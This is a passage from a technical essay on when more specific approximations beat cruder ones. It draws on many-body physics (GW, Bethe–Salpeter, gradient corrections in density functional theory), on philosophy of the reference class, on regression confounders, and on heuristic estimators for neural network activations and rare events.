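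Resummation therefore handles growing terms like those that ruined the coin-toss series. But it sets every diagram outside the family to zero, and some of those diagrams may cancel diagrams inside it. Holm and von Barth (1998) point out in *Fully self-consistent GW self-energy of the electron gas* that the series for electrons diverges or converges only conditionally, so a reasonable answer always needs an infinite set of terms, which physicists have to choose by physical reasoning.

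### Ladders without crossed ladders

Two particles, A and B, can attract each other by exchanging lighter particles. Physicists draw A and B as two parallel lines and each exchange as a rung between them. If the rungs meet both lines in the same order, the diagram is a ladder. Otherwise some rungs cross. There are n! ways to connect n points on one line to n points on the other, and only one is a ladder. With four exchanges, there is one ladder and 23 crossed diagrams.

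The Bethe–Salpeter equation adds up all the ladder diagrams, much as Dyson's equation adds up a chain. It would be exact if its input also included the crossed diagrams, but according to *Integral representations combining ladders and crossed-ladders* (2014), applications can hardly go beyond ladders.

One simple test is to make B extremely heavy, in which case it should act as a fixed source of force on A. Gross (1982), in *Relativistic few-body problem. I. Two-body equations*, found that the Bethe–Salpeter equation fails this test.

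The reason is visible with two exchanges. In the ladder, B takes up energy ω in one exchange and returns it in the other. Between the two, B's line contributes a factor 1/(ω + iε), where ε is a tiny positive number that makes the factor finite at ω = 0. In the crossed diagram the exchanges reach B in the opposite order, so B carries energy −ω in between and contributes 1/(−ω + iε). The sum is

1/(ω + iε) + 1/(−ω + iε) = −2iε/(ω² + ε²)

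With ε = 0.01 and ω = 1, the two factors are close to 1 and −1, and their sum has size 0.02. At ω = 0 both factors are −100i, and their sum is −200i. As ε shrinks, the sum becomes a spike at ω = 0, so only exchanges that transfer no energy to B contribute, as with a fixed source. The ladder diagram alone gives half of the spike, plus a part close to 1/ω that the crossed diagram would cancel.

The same cancellation happens at every order. According to *Two-pion exchange and strong form-factors in covariant field theories*, for particles without spin, the sum of all ladders and crossed ladders in the heavy limit exactly equals the sum of the ladders with B "on its mass shell". B then has the energy of a free particle with its momentum, as it does when the spike replaces its factor. Gross's equation puts B on its mass shell. It therefore leaves out part of every ladder diagram, but it gets the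 heavy limit right because the crossed diagrams would have cancelled that part.

In the heavy-mass limit, *Bethe-Salpeter equation: 3D reductions, heavy mass limits and abnormal solutions* finds a single solution for the bound state when all the crossed diagrams are included. Keeping only the ladder diagrams can also produce extra solutions that should not exist. The cancellation also fails if the exchanges are treated as instantaneous, even with the crossed diagrams included, so removing only one of the two approximations is not enough.

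Adding only the simplest crossed diagram, which has two exchanges, is a natural compromise. *Crossed-boson exchange contribution and Bethe-Salpeter equation* compares the result with a calculation by Nieuwenhuis and Tjon that includes every ladder and crossed ladder. The binding energies still differed considerably at strong coupling.

### Self-consistent electrons without vertex corrections

In a metal, each electron repels the others, which move away and weaken its effect at a distance. Write v for the bare repulsion between two electrons and P for the response of the others. The weakened, or screened, interaction W is a chain:

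W = v + vPv + vPvPv + … = v/(1 − vP)

P is negative for slow disturbances, so W is weaker than v. The GW method, which Lars Hedin proposed in 1965, uses W to calculate the energies needed to remove or add an electron. The function G describes how an electron travels among the others, and the self-energy Σ, like s in the chain above, describes their effect on it. The method sets Σ = iGW.

GW leaves out vertex corrections, which describe the attraction between an electron that jumps to a higher state and the vacancy it leaves behind. Diagrams for this attraction belong in both the polarizability P and the self-energy Σ.

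Σ depends on G, and G depends on Σ through Dyson's equation, so it seems natural to repeat the calculation until neither changes. Holm and von Barth did this for a uniform electron gas and compared three versions. G₀W₀ goes through the equations once, starting from independent electrons. GW₀ updates G but keeps the original W, and GW updates both. The table shows the results at the density of sodium, with energies in rydbergs per electron.

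| | G₀W₀ | GW₀ | GW | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the main peak in the spectrum | 0.645 | 0.702 | 0.793 | – |
| Bandwidth compared with free electrons | Narrower | 5–10% wider | Over 20% wider | About 10% narrower |
| Satellite peaks | Reasonable | Reasonable | Broad and featureless | Distinct peaks |
| Total energy | – | – | −0.156 | −0.155 |

The bandwidth is the range of energies that the electrons occupy. Its reference value is the approximate experimental result for simple metals. Satellites are weaker peaks that appear when removing an electron also sets off a plasmon, a collective oscillation of the other electrons. The reference value for the total energy comes from a Monte Carlo calculation that physicists regard as almost exact.

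Each step towards self-consistency made the bandwidth less accurate. Holm and von Barth trace this to two large contributions to the self-energy that nearly cancel. The Hartree–Fock part almost doubles the bandwidth, and in G₀W₀ the remaining, frequency-dependent part more than offsets this increase. Updating G multiplies most of the frequency-dependent part by the weight of the main peak, about 0.7, so it no longer offsets the Hartree–Fock part. Updating W as well raises that weight again, but the Hartree–Fock part grows even more.

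The satellites disappear because the updated G already contains them. When P is built from this G, it includes absorption at the plasmon's frequency, which smears the plasmon out. Vertex corrections in P should largely offset the change in G. Physicists had long known that it was a mistake to add vertex corrections without updating G. In the self-consistent calculation, the mistake is to update G without adding vertex corrections.

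The total energy, however, was excellent. Holm and von Barth had not expected this from a theory that does not properly treat electrons at close range. They suggest that errors at short distances offset errors in the screening at long distances.

### Adding the vertex corrections

Later work supports the idea of a cancellation, though not every test did. According to *Self-consistency and vertex corrections beyond the GW approximation*, calculations showed that the diagrams omitted from GW are not small individually but tend to cancel, whereas physicists had first taken GW's success as a sign that these diagrams were negligible.

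Förster and Bruneval (2024), in *Why does the GW approximation give accurate quasiparticle energies?*, measured this for the molecules in a standard test set called GW100. They calculated the energy of the highest occupied level, starting from Hartree–Fock theory without repeating the calculation to self-consistency, and compared the results with CCSD(T). Corrections based on the bare repulsion gave these average shifts, in electronvolts:

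| Vertex corrections | In the screening | In the self-energy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order only | 0.17 | −0.13 | 0.04 |
| All orders | 0.41 | −0.21 | 0.20 |

At first order, the two corrections nearly cancel, so the result is almost the same as plain GW. Including both at all orders consistently improved on GW. Correcting only the screening also lowered the average error, but it was much less reliable than using both corrections and produced large errors for some molecules.

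The size of a vertex correction also depends on whether the vertex uses the bare or the screened repulsion. For chains of linked benzene rings, Förster and Bruneval found that the all-order correction to the self-energy grew rapidly with chain length when they used the bare repulsion. When they used the screened repulsion, the combined correction for the highest occupied level stayed at about 0.1 eV.

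Vertex corrections have not always corrected the errors that self-consistency introduces. In *Spectra and total energies from self-consistent many-body perturbation theory*, Schindlmayr, Pollehn and Godby compared three methods on a model system: self-consistent GW, a version of it with a vertex, and a method based on a different family of diagrams. The spectrum deteriorated similarly with all three methods. All three also raised the total energy, whatever the system's parameters, so they suspect that the good energies for the electron gas may be a coincidence. But Förster and Bruneval cite several studies in which vertex corrections improved the satellites and band gaps of self-consistent GW. The outcome probably depends on which vertex diagrams a calculation includes.

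A badly chosen set of corrections can even give an impossible spectrum. The height of a spectrum at a given energy is a probability density, so it can't be negative. But according to *Diagrammatic expansion for positive spectral functions beyond GW* (2014), adding vertex corrections in the straightforward way makes it negative at some energies.

As a simplified example, suppose the height is (a + b)², where a comes from GW and b from the vertex. This expands to a² + 2ab + b², and keeping only the terms up to first order in b leaves a² + 2ab. If a = 1 and b = −0.8, the truncated sum is −0.6, while the full square is 0.04. The 2014 paper repairs the spectrum by adding the diagrams needed to complete the square. A sparse list of covariances can also give a negative variance, but there the missing terms are harder to find.

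### A gradient correction that makes atoms worse

In density functional theory, one correction makes the estimated energy of even a single atom less accurate. The theory has to approximate one part of the energy, called the exchange-correlation energy. Exchange arises because electrons of the same spin can't be in the same place, and correlation is the further reduction in energy that comes from electrons avoiding one another. The local density approximation treats each small region of a material as part of a uniform electron gas with the same density n.

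An obvious refinement is to account for how quickly the density changes. The simplest such term is

C ∫ |∇n|²/n^(4/3) d³r

where ∇n is the gradient of the density. Shang-keng Ma and Keith Brueckner calculated C for correlation in 1968 and found 0.004235 at high density. Lu Sham's value for exchange, from 1971, was −0.001667. Together they give 0.002568.

A rough calculation for helium shows the effect. For the density n(r) = (2ζ³/π) exp(−2ζr) with ζ = 27/16, the standard textbook choice, the integral is 31.4ζ, or 53.0. The table gives the energies in hartrees, with commonly quoted values for the local and true correlation energies.

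| | Exchange | Correlation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local approximation | −0.905 | −0.11 | −1.02 |
| Gradient term | −0.088 | +0.224 | +0.136 |
| Local approximation plus gradient term | −0.993 | +0.11 | −0.88 |
| True value | −1.055 | −0.042 | −1.10 |

The gradient term improves the exchange energy but makes the correlation energy positive, which is impossible. It also moves the total in the wrong direction, increasing its error from about 0.08 to 0.22.

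The problem gets worse as the density rises. For a two-electron ion, the gradient term for correlation is 0.133ζ, so with a nuclear charge of 10 it would be about +1.3 hartrees, while the true correlation energy tends to a constant. *Review of approximations for the exchange-correlation energy in density-functional theory* (2021) makes the same comparison for the energy per electron, where the gradient term goes to plus infinity faster than the local term goes to minus infinity in the high-density limit.

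For exchange alone, the gradient term can help or hurt, depending on how smooth the density is. Perdew, Lebeda and colleagues (2026), in *Is there a density-gradient expansion for the electronic exchange energy?*, list exchange energies for a model metal surface that can be made sharper or smoother. These are the values with Sham's coefficient, in scaled units:

| Smoothness of the surface | Local approximation | With gradient term | Exact (within about 1%) |
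|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sharpest) | 0.89 | −0.32 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 2.44 | 2.22 | 2.18 |
| 10 | 5.51 | 5.40 | 5.38 |

At the sharpest surface, the gradient term has the right sign but is almost four times too large, well past the factor of two beyond which a correction increases the error. At the smoother surfaces, it removes most of the error.

### The hole around each electron

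The exchange-correlation hole explains why the local approximation does better than expected in atoms, where the density changes quickly. The hole is the change in density around an electron that results from other electrons being less likely to be found near it. The exchange-correlation energy is the electrostatic energy between the electrons and their holes. The sum rules state that the exchange part of the hole, which is never positive, adds up to exactly −1 electron, and that the correlation part adds up to 0, because electrons that avoid one another change position but not number.

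The local approximation automatically obeys the exact constraints on the exchange-correlation hole because it uses the hole of a real system, the uniform electron gas. The gradient expansion produces a hole that belongs to no physical system. The correlation part of this hole no longer adds up to zero, which Perdew and colleagues give as the reason the expansion is so badly wrong for correlation in real systems. The exchange part also breaks its sum rule and becomes positive in places, as *The density gradient expansion of correlation functions* (2013) explains. According to Burke, Perdew and Levy, in *Semilocal Density Functionals for Exchange and Correlation*, the gradient correction typically makes results worse for real systems.

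The expansion improves the hole close to the electron but fails far away, so John Perdew kept the near part and cut off the rest. For exchange, his procedure removes the positive parts of the hole and then ends it at the distance where it adds up to −1, while for correlation it ends the hole where it adds up to 0. The resulting energy formulas are called generalized gradient approximations (GGAs). *Generalized gradient approximation for the exchange-correlation hole of a many-electron system* (Perdew, Burke and Wang, 1996) describes a hole that gives the two best known GGAs, PW91 and PBE, and obeys the same sum rules as the local approximation.

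Correlation energies of atoms show how much a suitable gradient correction can gain. Savin and colleagues (1987), in *Non-local effects on atomic and molecular correlation energies*, give these values in hartrees, without the minus signs:

| Atom | Local approximation | Gradient-corrected | Experimental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium | 0.151 | 0.051 | 0.045 |
| Beryllium | 0.225 | 0.088 | 0.094 |
| Carbon | 0.359 | 0.150 | 0.158 |
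| Nitrogen | 0.430 | 0.187 | 0.188 |
| Fluorine | 0.641 | 0.311 | 0.324 |

The average error over all eight atoms in the list falls from 0.183 to 0.007. Atoms are an easy test for several gradient-corrected formulas of the 1980s, which had a parameter fitted to atoms, but PW91 has no such parameter.

### A mismatch between exchange and correlation

Physicists still disagree about the coefficients. Several derivations give an exchange coefficient of −0.002381, which is 10/7 times Sham's. The difference comes from the long range of the electric force. To avoid infinite integrals, Sham shortened the range, took the limit of slow density changes and then restored the full range. Leonard Kleinman and Seongbok Lee argued in 1988 that restoring the full range has to come first.

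In 2026, Benites, Rosado and Manousakis found that the way a calculation shortens the range of the interaction affects the split between exchange and correlation but not their sum. They concluded that neither part has a gradient expansion of its own. Perdew and colleagues disagree about exchange, partly because one derivation of the 10/7 value doesn't require shortening the range. They think the sum may well be right.

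If the exchange and correlation coefficients should add up to 0.002568, anyone who adopts the larger exchange coefficient has to raise the correlation coefficient from 0.004235 to 0.004950. Perdew and colleagues report that several widely used successors of the GGAs, including SCAN and r²SCAN, changed only the exchange coefficient. At high density, the coefficients in these functionals add up to 0.001854, about 28 percent too low. To their knowledge, only one functional, LAK from 2024, uses the matching pair. They suggest that the mismatch may explain why SCAN's exchange energies for rare-gas atoms are accurate to within 0.5 percent while its correlation energies are much less accurate.

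### Conservation laws as a guide

In these cases, it helped to choose the included terms so that an exact rule still held, namely the heavy-particle limit for ladders and the sum rules for the hole. Gordon Baym and Leo Kadanoff turned this idea into a general method in the early 1960s. They proposed judging an approximation by whether it conserves particle number, energy and momentum when an outside force acts on the system.

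Baym's construction starts from a single quantity Φ, a chosen sum of diagrams with no loose ends. The self-energy Σ is the derivative of Φ with respect to G, and the matching vertex is the derivative of Σ with respect to G. If G were an ordinary number and Φ were aG²/2 + bG⁴/4, then

Σ = aG + bG³

and the vertex would be a + 3bG². Adding the b term to the self-energy therefore requires three terms in the vertex, one for each G that can be removed from G³. Leaving out any of the three would break the conservation laws.

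Self-consistent GW is conserving in this sense, and Holm and von Barth checked several consequences. They found the correct density. They also calculated the total energy in two ways, from G directly and by gradually increasing the repulsion between the electrons, and the results agreed to about two significant figures. The change in total energy from adding an electron matched the spectrum. Holm (1999), in *Total Energies from GW Calculations*, also found energies close to Monte Carlo results. García-González and Godby, in *Self-Consistent Calculation of Total Energies of the Electron Gas*, found similarly close energies in two and three dimensions, even at densities where GW was not expected to work, and attribute this to the conservation laws. Schindlmayr and colleagues' results count against that explanation, since their self-consistent energies rose in every scheme.

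Of the three versions of GW that Holm and von Barth tested, the only fully conserving one had the worst spectrum. The response P inside W is built from two G's without the matching vertex, so W violates a sum rule. The total absorption of a disturbance should fall to zero as its wavelength grows, but in self-consistent GW it does not.

Exact rules also allow many different approximations. Gross found an infinite family of equations that all have the correct limit for a heavy particle. In Perdew's 1986 generalized gradient approximation (GGA), the correlation hole obeyed its sum rule for any cut-off, so he chose the cut-off that gave the right energy for neon.

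An approximation can also satisfy several exact rules but break others. Burke and colleagues note that nearly all the functionals of their time break a condition on how the energy behaves at low density. They also say that gradient corrections do not remove the self-interaction error. PBE obeys the sum rules for its hole but still has that error, which made its many-body expansion diverge for fluoride in water.

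## Should the more specific argument override the less specific one?

Sum rules and conservation laws rule out some approximations, but many approximations that give different answers obey the same laws. Someone with two estimates of the same quantity therefore still has to choose between them. Philosophers and logicians have a general principle for such choices, the specificity rule, under which the argument that uses more specific information overrides the other when two defeasible arguments conflict.

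### Birds, penguins and narrow classes

The usual example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic*, is a bird called Tweety. Birds usually fly, so we infer that Tweety flies. If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin, we withdraw the inference, because penguins don't fly. Every penguin is a bird but few birds are penguins, so the generalization about penguins is more specific, and it overrides the one about birds only where the two conflict. We still believe that Tweety has wings, because birds have wings and nothing about penguins contradicts that.

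Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of probability, applied the same idea to frequencies. To estimate the chance that a particular person will die next year, we need the death rate in some group, and each person belongs to many groups. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest group with reliable statistics. If only three people share someone's age, job and village, and one of them died last year, the group's death rate of 33 percent is too unreliable to be of much use.

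In the 1960s, the philosopher of science Carl Hempel set a similar condition for statistical explanations, which he called the requirement of maximal specificity. Suppose we explain a patient's recovery by saying that most people with the same infection recover after taking penicillin. Roughly, Hempel's condition requires that we know of no narrower group that includes the patient and has a different recovery rate. If we know that the patient's infection resists penicillin, the explanation fails.

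All three versions apply only when one class lies inside the other. Suppose 60 percent of patients over 70 recover from a disease, 95 percent of vaccinated patients recover, and nobody has data on vaccinated patients over 70. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* reports that Reichenbach's followers commonly hold that we can infer nothing about a vaccinated patient of 75, but argues that we can often draw a reasonable and informative conclusion.

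### Which estimate is the more specific argument?

A list of covariances defines the class of networks whose activations have those covariances. Adding the covariance of another pair of activations narrows the class. By this measure, covariance propagation is more specific than the mean-field estimate, and each higher cumulant order is more specific than the one before. The specificity rule would then always favour the estimate that uses the most correlations.

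Mathematicians often let the more specific argument override the less specific one. Christiano and colleagues give an example from Fermat's last theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If we treat being a sum of two cubes and being a cube as independent properties of a number, the expected number of solutions for n = 3 is infinite, so a solution should almost certainly exist. But an algebraic identity turns any solution for cubes into a larger one, so solutions of different sizes are not independent. Further analysis shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimated probability of a solution falls from 1 to 0.

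The general estimate was right in a case with no such identity. Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no positive integer solutions, but the independence argument predicts infinitely many, spread very thinly. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988.

Some arguments can't be ranked by specificity. For example, one estimate of the total weight of a graph's Hamiltonian cycles uses outgoing edges, and another uses incoming edges. The two use different information, and Christiano and colleagues note that they can even have opposite signs. Reichenbach's followers would decline to answer in such a case, but a heuristic estimator must return a number for any set of arguments. The estimate that combines the outgoing-edge and incoming-edge corrections is more specific than either estimate alone, but on graphs with power-law weights it was much worse than the naive estimate, which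 uses neither correction.

The philosopher John Pollock's distinction between rebutting and undercutting defeaters helps to explain such failures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, a rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of a conclusion, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion in this case. A known covariance between a and b defeats the presumption that they are independent and supplies a value to use instead. If b is also correlated with c, the presumption that a and c are independent becomes doubtful too, but the list supplies no value to replace it. An estimator that still uses zero for the covariance of a and c relies on a default that its own information has undercut.

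### A guarantee for true averages

The case for the rule rests on a short proof. Let X be the quantity to estimate. Let c be the average of X over all cases that fit some coarse information, and let f be its average over all cases that fit the same information plus some more. Statisticians call c and f conditional expectations. The error of c splits into two parts:

X − c = (X − f) + (f − c)

Squaring both sides and averaging gives the two squares plus twice the average of (X − f)(f − c). That last average is zero, because f − c is a fixed number once we have the finer information, and X − f averages to zero over the cases that fit it. So

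E[(X − c)²] = E[(X − f)²] + E[(f − c)²]

The finer estimate never has the larger mean squared error, and its advantage equals the mean square of the revision.

The best estimate of a fair die roll is 3.5, with a mean squared error of 2.92. If we learn whether the number is odd or even, the best estimate becomes 3 if it is odd or 4 if it is even. This always moves the estimate by 0.5, so the mean squared error falls by 0.5², or 0.25, to 2.67. The improvement is guaranteed only on average. If the roll is a 2 or a 5, the new estimate is further from the truth than 3.5 was.

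The four-neuron example with inputs a, b and c also fits the formula. Adding the covariance of a and b changed each estimated variance by 1.4, and the mean squared error fell by 1.96, the square of 1.4. The agreement depends on averaging over all four patterns of weights. If a network had only the two patterns whose estimated variance was already correct, the same revision would raise the error from 0 to 1.96.

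Christiano and colleagues add a practical argument for the rule: the alternative seems to be ignoring evidence. Suppose A, B, C and D have mean zero, A and B have covariance 1, and so do C and D. An estimator that ignores both covariances estimates the average of ABCD as 0. One that uses them, and sets the fourth cumulant and the other covariances to zero, gets 1. If all four variances are also 1, then A always equals B and C always equals D, so the product is A²C², which is never negative, and 0 is the lowest possible average. They regard the covariances as strong evidence, even though this kind of argument can lead to unreasonable estimates when taken alone. They fear that an estimator that starts to ignore such evidence may have to ignore essentially all of it.

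Valid arguments can still move an estimate back and forth. For a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴, which has no solutions, Christiano and colleagues list successive estimates of the chance that one exists:

| Argument added | Estimated chance of a solution |
|---|---|
| Independence alone | 2.8% |
| No solution has 6 as the larger of a and b | 2.3% |
| Multiplying a solution by a whole number gives another, so only new ones count | 1.4% |
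| Fourth powers are more common at the low end of each range | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

The last two arguments are as valid as the others, but both move the estimate away from the true value of zero. The guarantee allows this, just as it allows a bad result for some rolls of the die.

### Specific information and accurate approximation

The guarantee applies to averages over all the cases that fit the information. A truncated estimate is usually not such an average, because it combines the known terms with default values for the rest, and those defaults may be incompatible with the known terms. If X and Y have covariance 0.9, as do Y and Z, then the covariance of X and Z can't be zero. Likewise, a fourth cumulant of 100 rules out a sixth cumulant of zero. Learning that Tweety is a penguin didn't contradict the general fact that birds have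 wings, but in these estimates the new information makes some of the remaining defaults false. Even a default that is consistent with the known terms can be wrong on average, as in the sum A + B + C when C always equals −A.

Reichenbach could obtain the frequency for a narrow class by counting its members. Nobody has counted the networks with a given set of covariances, so the estimator has to calculate their average, and that calculation can be poor even when the information is good. The specificity rule ranks the information but not the methods for turning it into a number. For example, with the same two covariances of 0.9, setting the unknown third covariance to zero gives X − 2Y + Z an impossible variance of −1.2, while maximum entropy gives 0.42.

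Another example, based on a distinction from Christiano and colleagues, is a logic circuit with 30 inputs. Suppose the default estimate is that it outputs 1 half the time, and that 1,000 randomly chosen input combinations all give 1. A deductive estimator replaces its guess only for the combinations it has checked. There are about a billion combinations, so its estimate rises from 0.5 to about 0.5000005. An inductive estimator treats the checked combinations as typical and, from the same samples, puts the probability near 1. Christiano and colleagues want deductive estimators because these show why a circuit behaves as it does, but they accept that the samples are much more convincing evidence of how often it outputs 1.

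A more specific argument should override a less specific one when the estimator averages correctly over everything that remains unknown. For truncated estimates, we also need a reason to think that the defaults for the omitted terms are right on average. Random weights can provide one, because the omitted terms then have no systematic relation to the included ones.

### Arguments chosen to mislead

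Even a good default fails if someone chooses the arguments to mislead. Take a sum of 100 signs, of which 50 are +1 and 50 are −1. The true total and the default estimate are both 0. If someone reveals the 50 positive terms, each with a correct calculation, the estimate rises to 50. Revealing 50 terms at random would typically move it by about 5. An inductive estimator would do worse and guess 100.

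Christiano and colleagues work through a series of such cases and show that several natural remedies fail. In all of them, the estimator adds up the terms it has seen and sets the others to zero. For a finite sum, listing only the terms with the wrong sign can make the estimate arbitrarily bad. They then ask whether the estimate would settle down if the estimator saw enough arguments. Consider the infinite sum

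X = f(1)/1ˢ + f(2)/2ˢ + f(3)/3ˢ + …

where each f(x) is +1 or −1 at random and s is between ½ and 1. With s = ⅔, the average of X² is 3.6, so X is usually within about 2 of zero. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity. Those among the first million come to about 149. However many terms the estimator has seen, someone can always raise or lower its estimate as far as they like by revealing more.

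The problem is milder for finite sums. If a sum of N terms has standard deviation ε, cherry-picking can make the estimate wrong by about ε√N. For the variance of a neuron with 256 inputs, the error could be about 16, which matches the earlier estimate for covariance terms that all have the same sign.

Another remedy is a debate in which one side picks arguments that raise the estimate and the other picks arguments that lower it. Christiano and colleagues change the example so that f(x) is 2 with probability one third and −1 otherwise, which still averages to zero. Each side reveals one term per round. The k-th term that raises the estimate is about 2/(3k)ˢ, and the k-th term that lowers it is about 1/(1.5k)ˢ. The first is larger for any s below 1, so the estimate rises a little each round. With s = ⅔, it reaches about 5 after 1,000 rounds and about 59 after a million, although the true sum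 is usually within about 3 of zero.

Estimates can also keep oscillating when the answer has proven limits. In the next example, X is the highest value that the running total keeps returning to, with any total above 1 replaced by 1 and any total below −1 replaced by −1, so X lies between −1 and 1. The signs are random again and s is ⅔. If someone reveals enough negative terms to add up to less than −100, the estimator will calculate that the sum of the remaining terms, which has a standard deviation of about 1.9, has almost no chance of making up the difference. It will then put X very close to −1. The negative terms among roughly the first 310,000 are enough. Someone can then reveal enough positive terms to push the estimate close to 1, then more negative terms to push it back, and so on forever. By combining this example with the previous one, Christiano and colleagues get a debate whose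 estimate never stops oscillating.

They conclude that a robust estimate has to account for how the arguments were selected. In the example of 100 signs, an estimator given the fact that it had every positive term would treat the rest as negative and return to 0. Similarly, if someone picked an argument because it raises the estimate the most, the absence of a stronger one is itself evidence. A heuristic estimator, as they define it, receives only the arguments, so it can't account for their selection. They still consider its output reasonable when nobody has cherry-picked the arguments.

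They think the problem is limited to badly behaved quantities, such as sums whose positive and negative parts are each infinite. They say that if cherry-picking could prevent convergence for any quantity, it would call the whole project into question. They find it plausible that some condition would guarantee convergence, but they don't know how to define it.

Selection also affects the network itself. Wu and colleagues repeat a conjecture that an estimate based on a network's mechanisms can match or beat any other procedure if the estimator also receives the training history or selection process behind the weights. They think this information is probably necessary for trained networks and for networks chosen by an adversary. The same weights could come from a random draw or from a search for a network that fools the estimator, and the right default for the missing terms would differ between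 the two.

### Controlling for some confounders

Social scientists face a similar problem when they use regression to estimate the effect of one variable on another. Confounders, which are other variables related to both, bias the estimate. Researchers often add as many relevant control variables as they can, assuming that each one removes some of this bias. Clarke (2005) argued in *The Phantom Menace* that the mathematics of regression does not support this assumption.

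Suppose that tutoring raises a test score by 5 points. Students who get tutoring tend to have weaker earlier grades, which makes their scores 4 points lower than those of other students, and richer families, which makes them 3 points higher. If grades and income are otherwise unrelated, the results are:

| Controls | Estimated effect of tutoring | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | −1 |
| Family income | 1 | −4 |
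| Earlier grades | 8 | +3 |
| Both | 5 | 0 |

Adding either control alone makes the estimate worse, for the same reason that adding a single covariance can. Clarke, Kenkel and Rueda (2018) showed in *Omitted Variables, Countervailing Effects, and The Possibility of Overadjustment* that this can happen when two confounders bias the estimate in opposite directions.

In this example, the guarantee for finer information applies to the regression's predictions of test scores. With enough data, adding income can't make them worse, because the fit could always give income a weight of zero. The guarantee doesn't cover the estimated effect of tutoring, which can become less accurate. Similarly, adding a covariance to the description of a neural network layer makes it more complete, but may make the estimated variance of a particular neuron in the next layer less accurate.

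Vance and Ritter (2012), in *The Phantom Menace of Omitted Variables. A Comment*, gave a different defense of control variables. They showed that adding one can reduce the variance of the estimated effect, especially when the control is only weakly correlated with the variable of interest. A control that explains much of the outcome reduces the noise, but if it closely tracks the variable of interest, their effects are harder to separate. Clarke (2012) replied in *More Phantom Than Menace* that such a reduction in the estimated standard errors was unlikely and that the drawbacks of adding a control were too large. Their dispute concerns random error, so even where Vance and Ritter are right, an added control could still increase the bias.

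### Four amended rules

The specificity rule can still fail if a refined estimate may override a cruder one only when it includes every group of a given size. This condition would exclude the list of 50 positive signs and all partial lists of pairs. But in narrow random networks, raising the cumulant order K can increase the error even though each order is complete. Similarly, for the triangle of variables whose couplings favor opposite values, the Bethe approximation includes all three pairs but is less accurate than the mean-field estimate when the couplings are strong. The condition would also forbid some useful corrections, such as the 257 numbers that Wu and colleagues add to covariance propagation.

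Another condition is that the result must be realizable. This would exclude negative variances, but not the estimate of 4.4 for a sum whose true variance is 3, even with the gaps filled by maximum entropy. It can also exclude the better of two estimates. For X − 2Y + Z, the estimate of −1.2 was closer to the true variance than the mean-field value of 6.

It may also be impractical to enforce. Christiano and colleagues give the example of the permanent of a matrix. To calculate it, take every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, multiply the chosen entries together, and add up the products. For a positive semidefinite matrix, the permanent is never negative. The 3 × 3 matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −½ everywhere else has a permanent of

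1 + 3(¼) + 2(−⅛) = 1.5

An estimator that knows only the last two products and sets the other four to zero gets −0.25. Raising the estimate to zero has the same drawbacks as it does for a negative variance. Christiano and colleagues know of a better method only when the listed ways of choosing entries, viewed as rearrangements of the columns, give the same result whichever order they are applied in. For other lists, they don't know how to get a reasonable estimate in polynomial time.

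Conservation laws and sum rules are a more selective test, and they led to much better gradient corrections in density functional theory. But of the versions of GW that Holm and von Barth tested, the only fully conserving one had the worst spectrum. PBE's many-body expansion also diverged for fluoride in water, even though PBE obeys the sum rules for its exchange-correlation hole.

Exact rules can also fail to constrain the part of an estimate that is wrong. For any number z, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, so a neuron's average output minus the average output of the same neuron with its weights reversed must equal the average of z. The Gaussian formula for the ReLU always obeys this rule, because the terms containing φ cancel and

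μΦ(μ/σ) + μΦ(−μ/σ) = μ

This holds for any σ, so the rule can't detect a wrong variance.

The closest equivalent of conservation laws for heuristic estimators is a list of six properties that Christiano and colleagues want them to have. An estimator should:

- leave constants unchanged;
- estimate a sum as the sum of its estimates for the parts;
- ignore irrelevant arguments;
- give the same answer if arguments are repeated or reordered;
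- treat quantities as independent when no argument connects them;
- respect proofs that a quantity is not negative.

Cumulant propagation has every property except the last. Adding that one would not fix the estimate of 4.4 either, because it violates no bound.

The remaining condition is to accept a refined estimate only after checking it against samples. This works well for ordinary averages. The variances of 4.4 and 3 imply average ReLU outputs of 0.837 and 0.691, and with 1,000 samples the standard error is about 0.03, small enough to tell which estimate is closer. But samples can show which of two estimates is closer only if the sampling error is smaller than the gap between them. When both estimates are already very accurate, the check takes more computation than either estimate, and the sample average becomes the better answer.

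The check fails for rare events, where an estimate from the weights would be most useful. The K = 3 method of Wu and colleagues, which took about as much computation as 5,695 samples, outperformed every other method they tested down to probabilities almost 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695. If the true probability is 100 times smaller than 1 in 5,695, a check with 5,695 samples finds no events 99 percent of the time. It would also find none 90 percent of the time if the true probability were ten times higher, so it could hardly distinguish a good estimate from one that is ten times too low. In an extreme case from Christiano and colleagues, distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples.
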